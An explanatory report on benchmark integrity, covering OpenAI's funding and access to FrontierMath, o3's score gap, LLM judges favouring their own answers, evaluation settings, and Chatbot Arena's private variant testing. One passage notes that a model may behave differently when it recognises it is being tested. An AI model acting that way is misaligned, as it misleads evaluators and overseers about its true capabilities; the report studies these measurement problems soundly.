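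The best-documented dispute over who controlled a test's questions concerns FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson announced it in *FrontierMath* on 8 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. Each answer is a number or other mathematical object that a computer can check, and reviewers looked for problems whose answers a model could guess. None of the six leading models tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

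The FrontierMath announcement did not mention who had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, from January 2025, explains that the investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot and that OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI provided money and technical expertise, and it owns the problems. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else.

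Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement, and OpenAI agreed only shortly before presenting its o3 model on 20 December. Epoch added a line to its paper that day thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not say that OpenAI owned the problems or had access to them.

In January 2025, one of Epoch's contractors complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors hadn't known an AI developer was paying for the work or would receive the results. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided even emailing about the problems, to keep them from leaking. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI company was funding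 the work, but it hadn't done so systematically or named the company.

Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Contributors replied that they couldn't check this, and that even without training on the problems, OpenAI could use them to tune its models, which its rivals couldn't do. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders can't verify this either, though it may well be true.

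### The holdout

Besiroglu's apology also mentioned a holdout set that would let Epoch verify results independently. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing the holdout set and had not yet verified OpenAI's score for o3. Glazer personally believed the score was legitimate.

Epoch clarified that OpenAI would receive the statements of the 50 holdout problems but not the solutions. OpenAI could still have used the statements to work out some of the answers. Epoch chose the 50 problems at random, so they are about as hard as the others on average.

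In 2025 Epoch added 50 harder problems to FrontierMath, called Tier 4, and the original problems became Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. OpenAI also has the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, and Epoch keeps the other 20 to itself.

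### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

In December 2024, OpenAI said o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, when no other available model could solve more than 2%. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that Epoch published its own results on 18 April 2025 for the version OpenAI had just released. That version scored about 10%, a reported gap of 15 points.

| | OpenAI's run, December 2024 | Epoch's run, April 2025 |
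|---|---|---|
| Model | Prerelease o3 | Released o3, which OpenAI had optimised for cost and speed |
| Computing budget | "Aggressive", in OpenAI's word | Probably smaller |
| Software around the model | OpenAI's own | Epoch's own |
| Problems | Probably the 180 in the November 2024 version | The 290 private problems in the February 2025 version |

Chance cannot explain the gap. With tests of these sizes, its margin of error is about 7 points.

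The computing budget is the best-supported explanation. OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's figure, according to BusinessGhana. If that score came from the same model with less computing power, the budget alone could explain the gap.

There is also good evidence that the model changed before release. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different reasoning test, had tested the prerelease o3. It stated that the released model was different and that every released version had a smaller computing budget than the one it had tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released o3 did significantly worse on the foundation's test. This evidence doesn't show how much the change lowered o3's score on FrontierMath.

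The new problems can explain only part of the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180 and the released o3 had solved the same 45 but none of the new ones, it would have scored 45 out of 290, or about 16%. It scored 10%, so something else must account for several points of the gap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also suggests that OpenAI's software may have been more powerful, but there is no separate measurement of that.

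OpenAI's access to the problems is a poor explanation for the gap. Epoch ran o3 on a set that was still mostly problems OpenAI had seen, so any advantage from seeing them should have raised both scores. For the same reason, the gap doesn't show whether access had inflated OpenAI's result. Comparing o3's scores on the open and held-out problems could have helped settle that, but Epoch does not appear to have published that comparison.

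### Held-out scores for later models

Epoch AI did publish the comparison for some of OpenAI's later models. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the figures for GPT-5 Pro, which combine two runs, and its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives those for GPT-5.2 Pro.

| Model | Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
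| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch found no evidence of overfitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro result, meaning that the model had not done better on problems OpenAI could see. All three models did better on the 20 Tier 4 problems OpenAI couldn't see, most likely because those problems are easier. If so, the difference in difficulty could hide a real advantage on the 28 it could see.

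On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on those whose solutions it didn't have. Epoch notes that this difference is not statistically significant, but with a margin of error of about 15 points, the true difference could be anywhere from −5 to +25.

A model from another company, such as Anthropic, would be a useful control because its developer has seen none of the problems. If Anthropic's model also scored 30 points higher on the 20 held-out problems than on the other 28, the difference would be due to difficulty. If it scored 45 points higher, OpenAI's smaller difference would suggest that access had helped on the 28.

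### Errors in the problems

The wording and answers of the problems affected scores more than expected. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues had mathematicians review a random sample of problems a second time and estimated that 1 in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

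In June 2026, Epoch AI released version 2 of FrontierMath Tiers 1-3. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the new version corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed similar. The old scores therefore understated how close AI was to expert mathematics, but they were nearly as good a guide to which model was best.

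An earlier correction shows how repairs can introduce a small bias. In January 2026, Epoch found a mistake in the statement of one Tier 4 problem and reran only the models that had scored over 10% on that tier. Two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem and gained credit. Weaker models could not gain credit because they weren't rerun, though they would probably have failed the problem anyway.

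FrontierMath's scoring rule also gives full credit for a correct final answer, however the model found it. GPT-5.2 Pro solved two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone, who judged that the solutions were valid but used unintended numerical shortcuts. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. Requiring a full proof might have lowered the scores on these problems.

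### Where the scores stand now

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led version 2 at its release, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, even though only OpenAI had access to the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model had scored 98% on Tier 4. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that by 12 September AI models had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and Epoch had declared the tier saturated. Scores this high can no longer separate the best models.

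Epoch's newer test divides control over the tasks and scoring differently. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures that nobody had proved or disproved as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, picked them from a public list of 652 for their interest and difficulty. A model passes only if it proves or disproves the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Every model gets the same problems and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%.

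No developer can have the answers to these problems in advance, and a proof checker verifies the solutions, so there is little to dispute about the marking. People still have to translate each conjecture into Lean, and a mistake in the translation could make the problem much easier than the original. The selection excludes every problem that AI had solved by August, so the 3% doesn't show how well models do on research problems in general.

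### Whether developers' own tests favour their own models

An outside author wrote FrontierMath, but a developer owned it. Developers also write their own tests, and their models sometimes come first. For example, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* describes a science test that OpenAI wrote and on which its own model scored highest. But GPT-5.2 may have led because it was the best model at science. Anthropic's models led two other OpenAI tests, *PaperBench* and *GDPval*, when those tests came out.

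There appears to be no good systematic study of whether developers' tests favor their own models. Such a study would need many tests of the same skills, some written by developers and some by outsiders, and would measure whether each developer's models rank higher on its own tests than on the others. It would also have to include tests that developers wrote but never published, since a company has little reason to release a test on which its new model does badly.

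### Tests that a model wrote

There is more evidence about tests that language models write. *Silencer* (Yuan et al., 2025) found that models score too high on tests they generated themselves. It traced the advantage to the subjects a model chooses, its writing style, and errors in its reference answers. For example, a model that wrongly treats two drugs as safe together may put that error in the answer key and then be marked correct for repeating it, while a model that answers correctly loses the mark.

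In *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-Generated Translation Benchmarks*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that a model had a similar advantage in translation when it wrote the test texts or marked the translations, and a larger one when it did both. An evaluator who needs a model to draft questions can therefore use several models from different developers, have people check the answers, and exclude the questions each model wrote from that model's score.

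### Models that judge their own answers

A computer can't easily check an essay or a piece of medical advice against an answer key, so evaluators often have a language model grade it. Self-preference is the tendency of a model used this way to rate its own answers higher than their quality deserves.

Early studies had trouble separating a model's bias towards its own answers from the quality of those answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared model judges with human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges gave it, and Claude v1 about 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The study had too little data to determine whether this was self-preference.

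Panickssery, Bowman and Feng suggested in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models favour their own writing because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models' preference for it grew in proportion. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) suggests instead that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. If so, a judge may also favour other models whose writing resembles its own.

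In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) controlled for quality by using mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers are objectively right or wrong. They found that stronger models preferred their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were better. But when a strong model had answered wrongly, it was more likely than a weak one to prefer its wrong answer to a correct one. This happened less often when the judge reasoned at length before deciding.

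*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) instead used human ratings to control for quality, with more than 5,000 answers and nine judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified, and they also favoured other models from the same developer. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on text written by the judge or a related model, so the bias can also extend to other developers' models.

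These studies measure bias in different ways, so there is no standard number of points to subtract from a score. The effect also depends on how many answers are open to dispute. Suppose 40 of the 500 pharmacy answers from each of two models are wrong in ways that are hard to spot. If the judge passes 20 of these from its own model and 10 from the other, its own model gains a 2-point advantage. With 200 such answers from each model and the same pass rates, the advantage would be 10 points.

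### The case for tests by developers

Developers learn how their models fail from internal use and customers' complaints long before outsiders do. OpenAI's audits of programming tests also found faults that outside users had missed for months. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, lists expertise and cost as the main advantages of having AI companies write tests. Some tests also require repeated work with an unreleased model, for example to find the prompts that bring out a dangerous ability.

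Another advantage of involving the developer is money. One commenter on the LessWrong post estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Esposito and Zhang argue that private producers spend too little on good tests because they pay the whole cost but receive only part of the benefit. They also expect the cost to rise as models improve, since fewer people can write questions that are hard enough. Epoch approached several funders before it partnered with OpenAI, and FrontierMath might have been much smaller without a developer's money.

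However, Thurnherr and colleagues point out that the developer has a conflict of interest and that outsiders have less control over quality. They would give publicly accountable bodies a larger role where a bad test would do the most harm and private incentives are weakest, and where the work needs classified information. For example, a company's test of whether its model can help someone make a pathogen needs more outside control than its test of how well the model summarises emails.

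### Review, fixed rules and a second judge

Outsiders can review a developer's questions before anyone tests a model on them. FrontierMath shows that expert review alone can miss most errors, so it helps to have a second person solve each question without seeing the answer, as GSM1k did. Reviewers should also look for missing topics, since a test of drug interactions can have 500 error-free questions but none about children.

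The author should fix the scoring rules before the first run, including what counts as a pass, how to weight the topics, which tools are allowed, and what would justify removing or correcting a question. An outsider can hold a dated copy. If someone later finds a fault, the evaluator should search the whole test for the same fault, including the questions the favoured model passed, then rescore every model and publish both the old and new results. Epoch's public list of changes makes this kind of check possible.

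If a model marks the answers, a second judge model from another developer should mark them too. Suppose the two judges agree on 460 of the 500 pharmacy answers. Pharmacists can then mark the other 40, along with a random sample of the 460 in case both judges make the same mistakes. The evaluator should not tell the judges which model wrote each answer, though they may still recognise the style. If the two judges rank the models differently, the evaluator should report both rankings.

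### Questions to ask about authorship

- **Who wrote, paid for and owns the questions?** The answer should name the developer, because "an AI company" does not tell contributors or readers whose model might benefit.
- **Who has the questions, and who has the answers?** Ask for the number of each and the date on which the developer received them. If there is a holdout, ask how its items were chosen and how a rival's model does on them.
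- **Which models did the author use while writing the test?** A model that helped to write or filter the questions should not appear in the ranking without a note.
- **What changed after the first results?** Ask for every removed question, corrected answer and revised rule, with the score of each model before and after.
- **How many errors did independent solvers find?** A statement that experts reviewed the questions is much less informative.
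- **Who marked the answers?** If it was a model, ask which developer built it, how often it disagreed with people, and whether it was more lenient towards its own developer's models.

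## Who ran the test, with what settings and how many times

Two evaluators can give the same model the same questions, use the same answer key and still report different scores, because each decides how to run the test. These decisions usually change the score by a few points at most on a simple multiple-choice test, but they can nearly double it on a test of agents.

### What each setting does to a score

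GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 hard science questions with four options each. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public programs for running it, and each uses a differently worded prompt. Their defaults for temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, range from 0 to 1. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much, so the prompt probably made little difference.

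A prompt matters more when it tells the model what to do if it is unsure. AssistantBench, a test of finding information on the web, tells agents not to guess. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes gave no answer even after finding the right information, because it wasn't sure the information was enough.

Agents also need a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and controls what happens after each step. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch found that switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model. Kapoor and colleagues compared scaffolds written for one test with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on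 a short version of SWE-bench Verified. Using one scaffold for every model can also favour some models. On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better with BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

The number of attempts has a more predictable effect. Developers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model tries a question n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is

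pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n all fail. If 3 of 10 attempts succeed, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. A higher temperature can lower pass@1 but raise pass@100, as RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* points out, so the best temperature depends on which figure the developer plans to report. A developer can also collect many answers to each question and submit the most common one. This still looks like one answer per question, but it uses far more computing power than a customer would normally pay for.

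Kapoor and colleagues tested four models with less and more reasoning before each answer. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the extra reasoning lowered accuracy or left it unchanged. Their "high" setting allowed Anthropic's models only 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, so the finding may not hold for much higher limits.

An agent's score can also depend on the computer it works on. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands, with six different limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level cut crashes from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but hardly changed the score, because the model would have failed most of the tasks that had crashed anyway.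 Removing the limits added almost 4 more points, because the model could then install large software packages and run heavier programs. On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, raising the limits to five times the baseline added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of under 3 points on such tests unless they know that the setups matched.

Evaluators may not get the model they asked for, as NAAIMES warns. Epoch found that scores on GPQA Diamond depended on the host for every open model it tried. Some hosts cut off long answers or returned empty ones. Amazon's service, which Epoch reached through an intermediary, never received gpt-oss's reasoning effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without changing its name or telling anyone. The format of the requests can also matter. The Chinese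 developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer service test, between its own format and the standard one.

Finally, whoever runs the test has to decide what to do when the model gives no answer. In its experiment with hosts, Epoch counted a question as wrong if the host still returned an error after three retries, which made models on overloaded hosts look worse. For its published scores, Epoch normally makes sure no errors remain.

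Evaluators must also choose how to score refusals. Suppose the pharmacy model answers 400 questions correctly and 75 wrongly, and declines to answer 25. It scores 80% if refusals count as failures and 84% if they are left out. The 80% is more useful to a pharmacist, who gets no help from a refusal. In a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, however, counting refusals as failures can make the model seem unable to answer when a differently worded request might get the answer. Evaluators should therefore count wrong answers, refusals and technical errors separately.

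### Developers' scores and outside reruns

Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA Diamond scores with its reruns of the same models, taking the best model it had tested from each developer:

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
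| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |

None of these gaps is statistically significant. Epoch also included a Mistral model, but the score it used for comparison came from a third party.

Six of the seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch got, and across all seven the developers' scores averaged 1.1 points higher. Epoch's test could easily have missed a real gap of that size, because its standard errors were 2.0 to 3.2 points. Those are close to the standard errors for a random sample of 198 questions, but Epoch and the developers used the same 198, so a paired comparison would have been more sensitive. Developers may exaggerate slightly, or they may know which settings suit their models. A gap of about a point would rarely change a decision.

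Gaps are larger for agents. According to gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch's run and 76.3% in OpenAI's. The 8.3-point gap is too large to be chance with about 500 tasks. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers, but that could change a score by at most 3.2 points and probably changes it by much less. The post attributes the whole gap to the scaffold, which is plausible given how much scaffolds matter on this test, although the two runs may have differed in other ways too.

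Part of such a gap can come from the outside evaluator's setup. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its scaffold, its test environments and its limits on model output, then reran important models. The models scored significantly higher, so Epoch's earlier results had understated what they could do.

Most published scores have no outside rerun. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Different organisations had reported the same measure in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of these (52%) the results differed by more than the paper's threshold of 5%. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the threshold ignores the size of the test, and two answers on a 30-question test are worth almost 7 percentage points. The paper does not report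 whether developers' scores tended to be higher.

Readers usually can't find out why two scores differ. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of the results, and the maximum answer length from 95.6%. Among 180 pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider, the developers published none of these basic settings, while outsiders published 16.6% of them.

Different versions of a test can also share a name. Reuel and colleagues trace a GPT-5 score of 99.4% "on MATH" to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which used MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the full test. A developer's score on all of MATH would not be comparable. Epoch and Artificial Analysis both run many public tests, but *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a proposal for outside testing, notes that people mostly cite scores other than theirs.

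When evaluators have matched the settings, gaps between scores have often disappeared. CAIS's run of GPT-5.4, for example, matched OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at first differed from the official leaderboard because Anthropic's system stopped any task that briefly exceeded its memory allowance, while the leaderboard's system was more lenient. The gap for OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath is harder to resolve because the model, budget and problems all changed.

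### When an outsider gets too little out of a model

An outside result can also be too low. Kapoor and colleagues run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which was set up to compare models under equal conditions. They ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models on nine tests, for about $40,000. Before this, evaluators had used the same scaffold for at least four of these models on only two of the nine tests.

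HAL tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard with its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and reported a score of 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then told the team that the model did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The team spent three days checking this and published the results in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025):

| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
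|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.1 came first with CORE-Agent and last with Claude Code. Its drop was only four of the 45 tasks and may be chance, but Opus 4.5 gained 16 tasks with Claude Code. More spending doesn't explain that gain, since HAL's results pages, *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, list the cost as $87 with Claude Code and $169 with CORE-Agent. The team isn't sure of the cause. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

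Carlini also found marking errors. Some questions had more than one valid interpretation, and the marking software rejected answers with tiny rounding differences. Correcting eight tasks and removing one that nobody could complete any more raised the score from 78% to 95%. These errors mattered less when the best models scored about 20%, because weak models rarely got far enough to encounter them.

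The correction came from the developer's side, and the developer had an interest in a higher score. But the outsiders reasonably checked the claim before accepting it. If they had ignored it because of its source, they would have kept reporting less than half of what the model could do.

Outsiders can overstate a model's abilities too. The HAL team ran TAU-bench, the customer service test, with a scaffold from the benchmark's official files. They later discovered that the scaffold's examples came from the test itself and threw out those results.

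Money and equipment also limit outsiders. HAL skipped Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing test because the run would have cost about $20,000. Anthropic notes that a developer can reserve computers for its evaluations, while outsiders share the public service with customers and may get slower responses at busy times. These limits are mainly unfair to the developer in a commercial comparison, but they are more serious in a safety test, because a weak attempt by the evaluator can make a dangerous model look harmless. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, whoever runs the test.

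### The developers' case for testing in-house

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says in a report on third-party assessment that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety work but not replace it. It says that developers know their systems best, and that few outsiders have both skill at drawing out a model's abilities and expert knowledge of a subject such as biological weapons.

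The Forum gives outsiders three roles. In confirmation, they check the developer's work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or examining whether its conclusions follow from the evidence. In robustness assessments, they use their own methods, including attempts to break the model's safeguards. In supplementation, they provide expertise or staff the developer lacks. The Forum says confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous ability, while a model close to a threshold may need both confirmation and robustness assessments.

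Repeating every test is expensive, so assessors more often repeat those whose results are surprising, safety-critical or close to a threshold. According to the Forum, this can uncover programming errors, biased scoring and models that react strongly to small changes in a prompt. It also warns that an exact repeat may need a nearly identical model and full records of the prompts and scoring, which are often hard to get. Developers may also be unwilling to share techniques they consider trade secrets.

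The HAL case supports the Forum's point about skill. A capable university team, working in good faith, got 42% from a model that could score 78% before any marking errors were fixed. However, the Forum's members benefit from running the main tests themselves, and its report gives no figures for how often outside checks have changed a result.

Confirmation also can't catch an error that both sides share, such as a poor prompt that the outsider copies from the developer. Only an outsider who is free to try other methods can discover that the model is more capable than the developer thought. A developer that chooses which results the outsider repeats could also pick five that it is sure of and leave out a sixth.

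*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes a compromise in which an outside auditor runs the model once with the company's own tools and once with a standard setup, then publishes both scores. For Opus 4.5, the scores would have been 78% with the company's tools and 42% with the standard setup. A buyer who plans to use Claude Code would want the higher score, and a buyer with another scaffold would know not to expect it.

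### The best of 27 variants

Even with the right settings, a developer can get a better score by testing many times and publishing the best result. The most detailed evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

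P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

On the site's scale, a lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers found that some developers had tested several unnamed variants of a model at once without having to publish the scores. They counted 27 variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic laboratories. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and has models on the leaderboard.

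Even if Meta's 27 variants had all been equally good, each score would have been somewhat too high or too low by chance. Any one variant has about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 2 standard errors above its true level, but the chance that at least one of 27 does so is 1 − 0.97725²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores would be 2.0 standard errors too high.

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | If the standard error is 5 points | If it is 10 points |
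|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 22 |

Reporting only the best of many runs also inflates scores on ordinary tests. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of an agent had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, a developer that runs an agent 27 times and reports the best score gains about 3 points without improving the agent.

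Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is ordinary noise. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

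Their simulations give much larger effects, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its summary of the findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while its main text gives about 50 points from 20. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. By Arena's own calculation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points.

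The table helps explain the disagreement. Arena's figure of 11 points corresponds to a spread of about 5 points between variants, which is roughly what chance alone would produce with that many votes. The paper's figure of 50 points from 20 variants corresponds to a spread of about 27 points, which would require real differences in quality. Nobody outside these companies knows how much their private variants differed.

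Arena points out that users keep voting after a model's release, so a score that was high by luck falls back towards its true level, but a variant that users really prefer keeps its lead. Arena sees this as a benefit, because it helps developers find their best models. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by Arena's first reply, because letting companies keep their other scores private encourages them to game the system and hides how well they are really doing.

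### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Private testing also gives developers data. A company that runs a model on its own servers sees every prompt Arena users send to that model, and more variants receive more prompts. In the researchers' trial, going from one variant to three raised Cohere's share of prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. The site also showed some models much more often than others. At the peak, one model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of a day's contests, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka.

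This data could be useful because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the next month. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, changing only how much of the training data came from Arena. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, with GPT-4o judging the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B:

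| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge didn't improve. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much from real voters. That is a fair objection to the exact figure, but the experiment still shows that a developer can tune a model to the kind of prompt Arena users write without making it better in general.

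The paper also criticises how Arena retires models. The site had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but officially listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley–Terry model can rank two models that were never compared directly if both were compared with the same other models, but this works poorly if users' questions change after one of the two is removed. The difference in retirement rates between groups was fairly small: 88% for models with downloadable weights, 89% for fully open-source ones and 80% for proprietary ones.

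### What Arena changed

Arena rejected the accusation of favouritism. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that large companies submit more because they build more. Arena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It said it showed the best models more often because users prefer them.

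Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations. Arena's rules now, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, follow some of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives results for unreleased models only to the developer |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no fixed number |
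| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show models in a way that reduces uncertainty about the ranking | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Public list |

Arena has also made changes that the paper didn't ask for. If users voted on a model before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in, so that a lucky early score isn't treated as final. If a model appears on the leaderboard before its general release, its developer must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Under the April 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers could choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The current rules no longer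 include this provision.

Readers of the leaderboard can therefore be fairly confident that a score without the preliminary mark isn't just luck, but they can't tell whether the model was the only one its developer tested or the best of 27.

### What to publish so that others can repeat the run

Reuel and colleagues use a very short list of settings to decide whether someone could repeat a run. It consists of the temperature and the maximum length of an answer and, for agents, also the scaffold, the plan of the evaluation and its limits. They acknowledge that this leaves out the hardware, which made a difference of 6 points in Anthropic's experiment. A more useful minimum would be:

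| Part of the run | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, date, host and reasoning setting, and whether customers can get the same version |
| Questions | Version of the test, and a list of any tasks left out |
| Prompt | Full text, including the system prompt, and the temperature |
| Scaffold | Name, version and tools, and whether the model had internet access |
| Limits | Tokens, time and money per task, and the memory at which the computer stops a task |
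| Attempts | Number per question, and how the evaluator turned them into one score |
| Failures | Separate counts of wrong answers, refusals and technical errors |
| Selection | Number of full runs and model variants tested, and the rule for choosing which to report |

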